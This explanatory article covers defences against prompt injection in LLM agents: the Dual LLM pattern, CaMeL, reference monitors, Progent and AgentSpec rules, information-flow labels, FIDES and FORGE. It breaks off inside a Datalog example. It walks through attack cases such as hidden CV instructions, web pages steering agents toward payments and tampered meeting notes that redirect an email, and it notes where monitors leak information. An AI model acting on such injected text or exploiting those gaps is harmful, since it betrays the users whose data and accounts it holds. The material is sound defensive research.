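# Runtime guardrails and policy enforcement on top of architectural defences against prompt injection

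## Prompt injection and what separating the planner from untrusted data does

Runtime policy enforcement limits what an AI agent can do after an attacker has misled it. Code outside the language model checks each action the agent proposes, such as sending an email or running a command, against explicit rules, then allows or blocks it. These checks are needed because of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it was only supposed to read as an instruction. Architectural separation acts earlier, by keeping the part of the system that decides what to do away from text that strangers may have written. How much the runtime checks still have to stop depends on how much this separation already prevents.

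### Agents and the instructions they pick up

An agent is a language model that can call tools, in several steps, on someone's behalf. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop. The model receives a standing prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch background documents and reason about what to do next. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for example an email function with a recipient and a text. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, and the loop begins again. The developer's prompt, the user's request and whatever came back from a web page or an inbox are all in the same context, separated only by textual markers.

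Indirect prompt injection takes advantage of this. The attacker has no direct access to the system and instead places instructions in material it will probably retrieve. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and found that text on a web page could steer Bing's chat assistant even when the person reading the page could not see it. David C gives a more everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview.

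An attacker who succeeds in injecting a prompt into an agent can use the agent's tools. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with privileges lets someone without them use its authority. Attackers are already trying this on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text designed to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. A month earlier, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the security nonprofit OWASP, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

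### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

SQL injection exploits a similar confusion: an attacker types a fragment of database code into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which give the database the structure of the query first, so that it treats anything arriving later as a value, not code. David C warns against expecting the same cure for prompt injection. A database engine processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. Training a model to rank instructions above data, or marking the data with special tags, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not have. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) add in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a parser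 can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar. They cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor further training reliably produces a usable separation.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the difficulty in mathematical form. A model of the usual kind turns each token into a vector, and it uses the same table of vectors for the developer's text and for the stranger's. Take one vector from inside the model and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The best possible guesser still errs at a rate of

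½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of vectors lie: 0 if they coincide, 1 if they do not overlap at all. The error disappears only when TV equals 1. At the input the overlap is plain, since words like "you" and "write" occur in orders and in data alike and get the same vector both times. Deeper in the model, where each vector has absorbed some of its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, and a critic could press them there. Nor does the theorem put a size on the error, which might be tiny in a well-trained model. But attackers do not send average text. They look for the wording that fails, and a small error rate leaves them something to find.

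*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) extends the point to learned filters. If a classifier has access only to the token stream, some input will have a non-zero probability of making it mistake data for a command. Neither result applies when a component outside the model tracks where text came from and uses that information to control tool calls, which is the basis of architectural separation.

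### Two models and a controller

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the best-known form of this separation in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It splits the agent into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools, and the design assumes that it may be compromised at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them, holds the actual data and gives the privileged model only names for it.

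When a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model receives only the variable name, not the content, and requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller runs the quarantined model on the email text and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. If the email contained an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model would process that order, and it cannot delete anything. Willison allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only when it is a choice from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can verify first.

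He also called his own solution "pretty bad". The protection fails if a programming mistake leaks untrusted text to the privileged model, or if a user pastes a stranger's text into the request. The pattern also rules out tasks in which the next step depends on the content of the data. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug-fixing agent whose planner has to guess what to fix because it cannot see the bug reports. The paper's remedy lets the quarantined model pass on numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an instruction written by the attacker. These values can still be false, and the paper's threat model excludes attacks that use false information.

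### Bob's document

Separating the planner from untrusted data does not protect against false information in that data. The standard example comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which presented a system named CaMeL. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model can plan the whole task from that request. It has the controller find the notes, use the quarantined model to extract the address and file name, then fetch the file and send it.

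An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step that deletes files or forwards the inbox, because the plan was complete before anything read the notes. But they can replace Bob's address with their own, or plant an instruction that makes the quarantined model return their address, and the controller will send them the document. They can also change the file name, so that Bob gets the payroll instead of the proposal he asked for. In each case, the controller runs only the steps the user requested, in the planned order. The privileged model cannot notice the wrong value because the design hides values from it. The attacker does not even need to inject an instruction, since a false entry in the notes can have the same effect.

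### What CaMeL adds

CaMeL keeps the two models and has the privileged one, its planning model, write a program. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
filename = ask_quarantined_model("the document Bob asked for", notes)
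document = fetch_file(filename)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. When a line requires reading text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores the answer as a structured value, such as an email address. If the program fails, the planning model writes another. In its comparison of defences, *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL runs much slower than filters because of these repeated attempts and the extra model calls.

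Separation alone would still let the attacker's address through. But an interpreter that executes every operation itself can also record which sources each value came from, and check each tool call against a policy before running it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) sketches the rules for a similar task: the program may always read the last email, but must ask the user before sending one to an address that isn't trusted. Under such a rule, the program would not send Bob's document until the user had looked at the unfamiliar address and approved it.

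CaMeL therefore contains two defences. Isolating the planning model prevents untrusted data from changing the program, and the policies check the values that flow through it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the same distinction and relies on the policies to catch an altered recipient or file name.

A system can also separate the planner from untrusted data without enforcing policies. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at given coordinates may log the user in, delete data or open a hostile site, depending on what the screen shows. Their planner writes a complete plan, with branches for the situations it expects, before any model has looked at the screen. Text on the screen could not add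 an action to that plan. However, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent down the branch written for real cookie notices and on to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues describe the plan as keeping its control flow integrity, because the attacker did not change its calls, their order or the conditions on them. It lacked data flow security, which protects the arguments of the calls and the values that select a branch.

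*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns that differ in how much they let an attacker control: action-selector, plan-then-execute, map-reduce, Dual LLM, code-then-execute (the one CaMeL uses) and context-minimisation. The action-selector pattern never feeds the result of an action back to the model, which removes the problem but also makes Bob's errand impossible. In the paper's plan-then-execute example, a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, and the boss's address is written into the plan before the agent opens the calendar. A hostile calendar entry can rewrite the body of that email but cannot redirect it. Bob's address is in the notes, so in his case the attacker can change the recipient too. What an attacker controls depends on which arguments the plan takes from untrusted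 data, and a user can change that unknowingly by phrasing the request a little differently.

Separating the planner from untrusted data determines which component chooses the steps. Each call must still be checked just before it runs to decide whether that step is acceptable with those arguments.

### How much separation stops in practice

Researchers have tested many of these defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Code checks the final state of the environment to determine the outcome, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which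 the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed, measured both with and without attacks. Readers need both figures because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

The benchmark has since grown. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) counts 35 attacker goals, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses 949 pairs of task and goal. Pairing eight more goals with each of the office suite's 40 tasks would account for the 320 additional pairs. Percentages from different years may therefore be based on different cases.

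CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended system, and Narisetty and colleagues report that no injection within its threat model succeeded. It needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The first version of the CaMeL paper reported 67% for the same system, and Tallam and Miller (2025) quote that earlier figure in *Operationalizing CaMeL*.

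A loss of seven points is modest, but other researchers' tests of CaMeL have not always found so small a loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against an adapted version on the original 629 cases, but the agent solved only 29 of the 97 tasks when it was not under attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also finds a substantial loss of utility. Results can vary considerably with the model and adapter code, so these runs do not refute the 77%, but they make it unwise to treat seven points as the loss inherent in the design.

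None of these totals separates the effect of the isolated planner from the effect of the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) come closest to separating them in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They ran CaMeL on the banking suite with and without its policies, using GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. They also sorted the suite's 144 pairs of task and attack into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a money transfer when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. Isolating the planner should stop these attacks without any policies. In the other 47, the attack could succeed without changing the plan, as with the plan for Bob's document.

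Without policies, attacks succeeded in 2 of 340 completed runs on the 97 pairs, where separation should have stopped every attack. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that took instructions from the file and called a matching tool for each. Because the user's request led to such a program, whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's steps even though the planner was isolated.

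Attacks succeeded in 3 of 282 completed runs on the 47 exposed pairs, but this low rate probably makes separation look more secure than it is. AgentDojo's standard attack is a message telling the agent to carry out a different task first, and in CaMeL that message reaches only a model with no tools. An attacker who knew the design would instead put their own account number where the plan was going to look for one. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any of the 588 completed runs. But the models also completed fewer banking tasks when no attack was under way. In 48 attempts by each model, GPT-5.2 completed 18, down from 32 without the policies, and MiMo-v2.5 completed 18, down from 34.

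## What a policy check on a tool call is

CaMeL's interpreter checks each tool call against a policy before running it. Designers of shared computers needed a similar check in the early 1970s, when people with different security clearances would share a machine and any of them might run a hostile program. The requirements they set apply just as well when the untrusted program is a language model.

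### The reference monitor

The US Air Force asked a panel of specialists how to protect such machines, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported their conclusions. Earlier defences had put a barrier around the computer and its users, but the panel assumed a malicious user who already has an account and can write programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user's programs may do.

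Such a monitor must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the check can switch it off. It must run on every access, which security engineers call complete mediation. Any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable. Finally, the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and always runs.

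Anderson showed how a real system, the Honeywell 635 computer, failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program that needed input or output called the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

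An agent's policy check is a reference monitor only if it meets Anderson's requirements. To keep the check tamper-proof, the developer must ensure that no tool lets the agent edit the policy file or restart the checking program with other settings. Narisetty and colleagues use Anderson's requirements as a checklist for agent defences. They count side channels, which let information out without passing the check, as failures of complete mediation. They also note that a policy written by a language model is hard to reconcile with the verifiability requirement. A language model that judges each call has the same problem, because nobody can test it on every input.

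Anderson's requirements describe the mechanism but not what the list of permissions should contain. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives two principles that help decide this. The first, least privilege, means that a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent sending Bob his document needs only to read the meeting notes, fetch a file and send an email, so it should not be able to delete anything. The second, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", as the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* word it. The policy therefore lists what the agent may do and blocks everything else.

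A policy can come closer to least privilege when its rules can describe more specific actions. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) pointed out that rules about files and other operating-system objects often only approximate what their writer wants. Rules about an agent's tool calls can be more specific. For example, a rule can let the agent send one email to a colleague, which is close to the task itself, instead of letting it use the network, which covers almost anything.

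### The agent as a confused deputy

Ordinary access control does not stop an agent that follows a stranger's instructions, because the agent has permission for the actions it takes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem in a compiler at Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

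No check had malfunctioned. The compiler was using two authorities, its own licence and the permissions of the user who ran it, and could not state which one it was using for which file. Similarly, an agent with access to a mailbox acts with the user's authority, but strangers may have written part of the text that determines its next tool call. When the agent sends an email, the mail server delivers the message because the login is valid.

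A policy check determines not only whether this user's agent may send email, but also whether it may send this email to this address. That limits what an attacker can gain from the confusion without removing it. Hardy doubted that such rules could ever be complete. The compiler could not refuse all file names outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files in that directory were also sensitive, and there would be more. Eventually, the conditions under which a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

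He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, but a user without a token for the billing file could not pass one on. CaMeL also uses the word "capabilities", but for the tags that record each value's sources and permitted readers.

### One decision, from proposal to outcome

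A check on a tool call begins when the model writes the call. At this point the call is only text, usually in JSON, a standard data format that lets a program read the tool's name and arguments without interpreting natural language.

Code then intercepts the call before it takes effect. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) wraps each tool, so that the agent calls the wrapper, which calls the real tool only if the policy allows it. Adding this to an existing agent took about ten lines of code. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) instead attaches its checks to the main loop of LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. These checks run before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

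The checking code next collects the facts that the rules need. Some are in the call itself. Others, such as the user's identity, the company's staff directory or the number of emails already sent, have to come from elsewhere. Their source matters because an attacker who has misled the model can make it falsely report, for example, that an address belongs to a colleague. Anderson's panel stated a related assumption, that a reference monitor is useful only if the system has correctly identified the user.

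Ordinary code then evaluates the rules. The same call, facts and rules always produce the same decision, regardless of how an email is worded.

If the policy allows the call, the call runs unchanged; otherwise, the policy determines what happens instead. Progent can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the agent in place of the tool's result. AgentSpec can also stop the agent or ask the user. In addition, it can run an action chosen in advance, such as increasing a self-driving car's following distance, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan a correction. Asking the model to correct itself is the weakest response to prompt injection, because the model may still have the attacker's text in its context. Any correction it proposes needs the same check as the original call.

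When a call goes to the user for approval, the system must define exactly what the approval covers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent whose user approves a reply, after which the monitor permits the next email whatever its contents. Before the agent sends the reply, an injected instruction can make it email private data to the attacker. That email uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted. Tying the approval to the call's exact arguments prevents this, because the agent can then send only the approved text to the approved address.

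When Progent refuses a call, it normally sends the agent a message that gives the reason, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original request, so an agent that merely chose a bad argument can still finish its task. An agent following an attacker's instructions may also try again, but its next call has to pass the same rules.

A refusal can leak information if the attacker can observe it, for example through an error message or a log. In Dongol's version with exact approval, an injected call that tries to send a private value succeeds only if that value equals the approved reply, so an observer who sees whether the monitor refuses the call learns whether the two are equal. The leak is small, but a policy whose decisions depend on secret data can produce it even when every decision is correct.

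### When rules conflict and when none applies

As first published, a Progent rule has five parts:

- an effect, which is to allow or forbid
- the name of a tool
- conditions on the tool's arguments
- a fallback, meaning the response if the rule blocks the call
- a priority number

For each call, the checking code takes the rules that name the tool and sorts them by priority, putting forbid rules before allow rules of equal priority. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If no rule applies, the code blocks the call.

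Blocking calls that no rule covers is called default-deny, and it applies the principle of fail-safe defaults. If a developer adds a tool for deleting files and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use the tool. This makes the agent less useful, but somebody will probably notice the mistake. Under a policy that allows calls by default, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

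Putting forbid rules first, known as deny-overrides, lets several parties contribute to one policy. For example, a company can forbid emails to outside addresses, and no allow rule that a developer adds later at the same priority can undo that. Priority numbers allow exceptions, because an allow rule with a higher number takes effect before a forbid rule with a lower one. However, this means that nobody can tell what a forbid rule guarantees without reading every rule above it. A later version of Progent removed the number from individual rules and uses priority only to order layers of general policies.

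Shi and colleagues also provide a checker that looks for overlapping rules before the agent runs. For each pair of rules about the same tool, a constraint solver searches for arguments that satisfy both sets of conditions. If it finds any, the checker warns the policy's writer. The solver can do this reliably only because the conditions are simple expressions, rather than arbitrary programs or instructions to a language model.

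By contrast, AgentSpec allows any action that matches none of its rules, because its rules only restrict. Each rule names a trigger (such as a bank transfer), a list of conditions to check, and an enforcement. A developer can still get default-deny by writing a rule that every action triggers and that blocks any tool not on an approved list.

The paper's tests on a simulated household robot include a smaller version of this. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, so it protects a laptop even if the rule's author never thought of laptops. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. The rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of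 the risks in the test, so the results show that the language can express such rules but give little evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

### Rules over tool names and arguments

The simplest policy is a list of the tools the agent may use. If the user wants a summary of recent transactions, leaving the transfer tool off the list is enough to prevent theft by bank transfer. But a list treats all uses of a tool alike. If the user wants to pay a bill, the list has to include the transfer tool, and then it doesn't restrict who gets the money.

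Conditions on arguments make that distinction. In Progent, a condition can compare a value with a limit, test whether it belongs to a fixed set, measure the length of a list or match text against a pattern. A rule for the bank might allow transfers of up to $100 to accounts on a list of known payees. Someone who gets onto that list could still steal money, but no more than $100 per transfer.

To limit the total loss from a hundred transfers, a policy needs a limit on the number of calls or on their total, and the monitor has to keep a record of what the agent has already done. Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so a developer would have to change the rules during the run to enforce such a limit. An AgentSpec condition is a function that can receive the history of the run as well as the proposed action, so it can easily count earlier calls. Dongol describes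 such monitors generally as a stored state, a function that decides on each call, and another that updates the state afterwards. For a limit of three emails, the state is the number sent so far.

### A policy for Bob's document

Suppose that Bob and the user work at the same company, whose addresses all end in `@example.com`. A short policy for the task, in a simplified form of Progent's notation and with all priorities equal, could be:

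```
allow   find_latest_meeting_notes
allow   fetch_file
allow   send_email
forbid  send_email  when not (recipient match "^[^@]+@example\.com$")
                    fallback request user inspection
```

The pattern accepts some characters other than `@`, followed by the company's domain. The dollar sign requires the address to end there. Without it, the pattern would also accept `bob@example.com.attacker.net`, whose domain belongs to somebody else.

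The rule about outside addresses looks like this in AgentSpec:

```
rule @outside_recipient
trigger send_email
check
  !is_colleague
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `is_colleague` is a short function the developer writes to test the address. The AgentSpec rule leaves the agent's other tools unrestricted, while the Progent policy blocks every tool it does not mention.

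If nobody has tampered with the notes, the agent fetches the proposal and tries to email it to `bob@example.com`. An allow rule matches and the forbid rule does not, so the email goes out. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address with one at another company, the forbid rule matches and the user has to decide whether to send the email. If the attacker has instead made the agent try to delete the user's files, the call fails because no rule covers the deletion tool.

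The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the file name from the proposal to the payroll. The agent then fetches the payroll and sends it to Bob, and the policy allows both calls. But the user might have wanted to send Bob the payroll, perhaps because he had taken over the company's accounts, and the tool calls would have been identical. A rule that takes only the call as its input must give the same answer in both cases, so it either allows the attack or blocks the user's legitimate request.

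Adding more rules does not solve this problem. Forbidding the agent to fetch the payroll protects that file but blocks legitimate requests for it, and, as Hardy objected, other files are confidential too. Having the user approve every attachment would work if the user read each file name carefully. Limiting the agent to one email per run would at least limit the loss to a single message.

The policy also lets through a substituted address if it belongs to someone else at the company. A tighter rule can help if a trusted source has the right value. Shi and colleagues describe a banking agent that looks up a payee with a tool that returns only verified accounts. After the lookup, the policy allows the agent to send money only to that account. The same approach would work for Bob's address if the staff directory supplied it, but not for the document, because the meeting notes are the only record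 of which file he asked for. The check cannot distinguish the user's choice of file from the attacker's without information about where the file name came from, which the call does not contain.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

A rule can also depend on what the agent did before the current call. Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it remembers all of a program's past steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it refuses every attempt to send. Applied to Bob's document, this rule would keep the payroll safe, but it would also stop the proposal from reaching Bob.

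For a monitor to enforce a policy, the policy must come down to a test, written here as `ok`, that meets three conditions:

```
(1) a set of runs satisfies the policy  ⇔  every run in it passes ok
(2) a partial run fails ok  ⇒  every continuation of it fails ok
(3) a run fails ok  ⇒  it already fails ok after some finite number of steps
```

The first condition means that the monitor can check a run without comparing it with other runs. The second is necessary because the program might stop before later steps repair a violation, so the monitor cannot let one pass. The third means that every violation happens at some definite point. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens.

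Rules over tool names, arguments and call counts are safety properties, since a forbidden call is a bad thing that happens at one step. When several monitors watch the same program and each can stop it, together they enforce all of their safety policies. Deny-overrides has the same effect within a single policy. Enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any looser one, but the strictest policy permits no runs and makes the agent useless.

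A monitor of this kind cannot make something good happen. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's payment from doing anything else before delivering, but the seller may simply stop. Similarly, a monitor can keep an agent from sending Bob the wrong file but cannot ensure that he gets the right one. It also cannot enforce a deadline, even though missing one is a definite bad event, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions as well as halt the program still cannot stop time, but they can enforce some policies beyond safety properties.

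The limit that matters most for prompt injection concerns information flow. Suppose an agent reads the payroll and then emails an outsider the single word "yes". Whether this reveals anything about the payroll depends on what the agent would have written if the figures had been different. The monitor cannot determine that, because it observes only one run. A policy against revealing payroll information therefore fails the first condition, and no monitor of this kind can enforce it exactly.

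Most users would not want the strictest form of confidentiality, noninterference, which requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on the user's private data. Dongol points out that it would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free hours, because the answer is meant to depend on a private calendar. Dongol instead requires that an injection reveal only what the same agent would have revealed if its model never obeyed untrusted text. Like noninterference, this property is defined by comparing runs, so Dongol establishes it with a mathematical proof about the agent and its monitor together.

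A monitor can still prevent unwanted information flow by enforcing a stricter safety property that rules it out. For example, it could block every outside email once the agent has read the payroll, which would stop the revealing "yes" but also harmless messages. A more selective monitor would record the sources of each value during the run and refuse only calls whose arguments came from sources the policy disallows.

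## Rules that depend on where data came from

A monitor that refuses tool calls because of where their arguments came from needs a record of those sources. Information-flow control keeps this record in labels attached to pieces of data. The software that runs the agent labels data when it arrives, copies the label to anything computed from that data, and checks it against the policy before a tool call takes effect. Labelling an agent's data is difficult mostly because anything in a language model's context may affect anything it writes, whereas an ordinary program's code shows which inputs each result depends on.

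### Labels for secrecy and for trust

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. In the simplest scheme, data is either secret or public, and either trusted or untrusted (also called tainted). A company's payroll is secret and trusted, while a stranger's web page is public and untrusted. Confidentiality labels help keep the payroll inside the company, and integrity labels help keep the web page from controlling what the agent does.

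In 1976, Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out what has to happen to labels when a program combines data. The result takes the combined label of all its inputs:

```
label(f(a, b)) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)
```

The join of the inputs' labels, written with the symbol ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. Joining secret with public gives secret, and joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. The result's label doesn't depend on what the function does. For example, if a program adds a public number to a secret number that is zero, the sum is labelled secret even though it equals the public number.

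Labels can also name people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes confidentiality labels that list a document's permitted readers and integrity labels that list its possible writers. A summary of several documents may go only to people allowed to read all of them. If the user, Bob and Carol may read the meeting notes, and the user, Bob and Dana may read a budget, then only the user and Bob may receive a summary of both. The summary's list of writers includes everyone who could write to either document, because any of them may have influenced it.

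Denning also found that if each operation respects the labels, any sequence of those operations does too. This requires permissions to be transitive, meaning that if data may move from A to B and from B to C, it may also move from A to C. A monitor can then check one step at a time without comparing the run with other possible runs, which keeps it within the limits that Schneider described. But it also refuses some harmless steps, such as publishing the sum above.

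### The Biba rule

Narisetty and colleagues relate agent defences to Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s. In this model, a program that reads data less trusted than itself drops to that data's level of trust, and no program may change anything above its own level. An agent influenced by untrusted text therefore may not authorise a trusted action such as a bank transfer, but it can still summarise the text or answer questions about it.

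This rule works without anyone having to recognise an attack. A harmless newsletter lowers the agent's level as much as a malicious one, so an attacker gains nothing from better wording. However, the level can only fall during a run, so an agent that opens the newsletter before paying a bill loses the authority to pay it, even though the user asked for the payment. The exception is endorsement, in which someone with the authority to do so declares a piece of data trustworthy.

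A stricter version of the rule forbids the program to read any less trusted data, so its trust level never drops. The Dual LLM pattern comes close to this. Its planner keeps its authority because it receives, at most, the category that the quarantined model chose for an email from a fixed set.

### Labels on each value in CaMeL

CaMeL's interpreter labels individual values, using the tags for sources and permitted readers that Willison describes.

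In the errand for Bob, suppose that anyone who can read a file can also edit it. The user, Bob and Carol have access to the notes, the user and Bob to the proposal, and the user and Dana to the payroll. The labels would then be:

| Value | Possible influences | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes`, `address`, `filename` | user, Bob, Carol | user, Bob, Carol |
| `document`, if it is the proposal | user, Bob, Carol | user, Bob |
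| `document`, if it is the payroll | user, Bob, Carol, Dana | user |

The document inherits labels from the notes because the notes supplied its file name. Carol cannot open the proposal, but she could have changed which file the agent fetched. Dana can open the payroll, but she is not a permitted reader of this copy, because from the choice of file she might infer something about notes she is not allowed to read.

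Costa and colleagues give an exact form of a rule that uses these labels. A tool may send data only if everyone who will receive it is a permitted reader:

```
recipients ⊆ readers(data)
```

Under this rule, the proposal can go to Bob. If an attacker has put their own address in the notes, the interpreter blocks the email because the attacker is not a permitted reader of the proposal. It also blocks sending the payroll to Bob, which a policy based only on the tool call had to allow. The payroll needs no rule of its own because the file's sharing settings already specify who may read it. The attacker could still substitute another file, but only one that Bob already has permission to open.

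The rule also blocks legitimate emails. People often send a file because the recipient has no access to it. If the proposal is in the user's private folder, the user is its only permitted reader, and the interpreter blocks the email to Bob even when nobody has tampered with the notes. The labels are correct, but the user wants to make an exception. CaMeL can then ask the user to approve the email.

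### Labels on the planner's context in FIDES

CaMeL's planning model never receives the results of tool calls, so a plan cannot change in response to what they contain. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. In FIDES, the planning model chooses one call at a time and can decide to read a result before choosing the next, but it loses some of its authority by doing so.

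FIDES labels the planner's whole context with the join of the labels of everything in it. When a tool returns data that would make this label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so in a list of emails, the planner might still receive the dates while the subjects and texts stay hidden.

The planner can pass a hidden variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also inspect the variable, which copies the contents into its context. This makes the context untrusted, so FIDES applies the Biba rule and no longer lets the planner take consequential actions. For example, an agent asked to complete the tasks in today's to-do list has to read the list, but if the list is untrusted, the agent is no longer allowed to carry out many of the tasks after reading it.

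FIDES can label a call separately from its arguments because the contents of variables keep their own labels. For example, a trusted planner can decide to send a message whose text came from an untrusted web search. A policy might require a trusted recipient but accept any text, so an attacker could change the text but not the recipient.

FIDES has two basic policies:

- A consequential call may go ahead only if the planner made the decision in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted.
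- A call that sends data may go ahead only if all recipients are permitted readers of the data.

The reader rule alone does not stop an injected instruction from triggering an email, but it limits who can learn anything from it. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues require a call to satisfy only one of the policies. If the user typed Bob's address and the name of the private proposal, the email could go out even though Bob is not yet a permitted reader, because a trusted request caused the disclosure. This does not help with Bob's original errand, because both values there come from the notes.

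The guarantee covers only the data that a call carries directly. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes.

### A graph of events in FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that developers can add to an existing agent without changing how it plans. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as events in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. When a model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to that message from every message in the model's history. It also draws an arrow from each tool call to its result.

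An event does not count as an influence on a later event just because it happened first. If two agents work in parallel and neither receives anything from the other, their events stay unconnected. A plain log of the run would put all the events in one sequence and lose this distinction.

In the errand for Bob, with an outside address in the notes, the events would be:

```
e1  the user asks the agent to send Bob the document
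e2  the agent asks for the meeting notes
e3  the notes arrive                          untrusted input
e4  the agent asks for the file they name
e5  the file arrives                          sensitive input
e6  the agent tries to email the file to the outside address
```

The policy is written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". With slightly different variable names, the paper's main example is:

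```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

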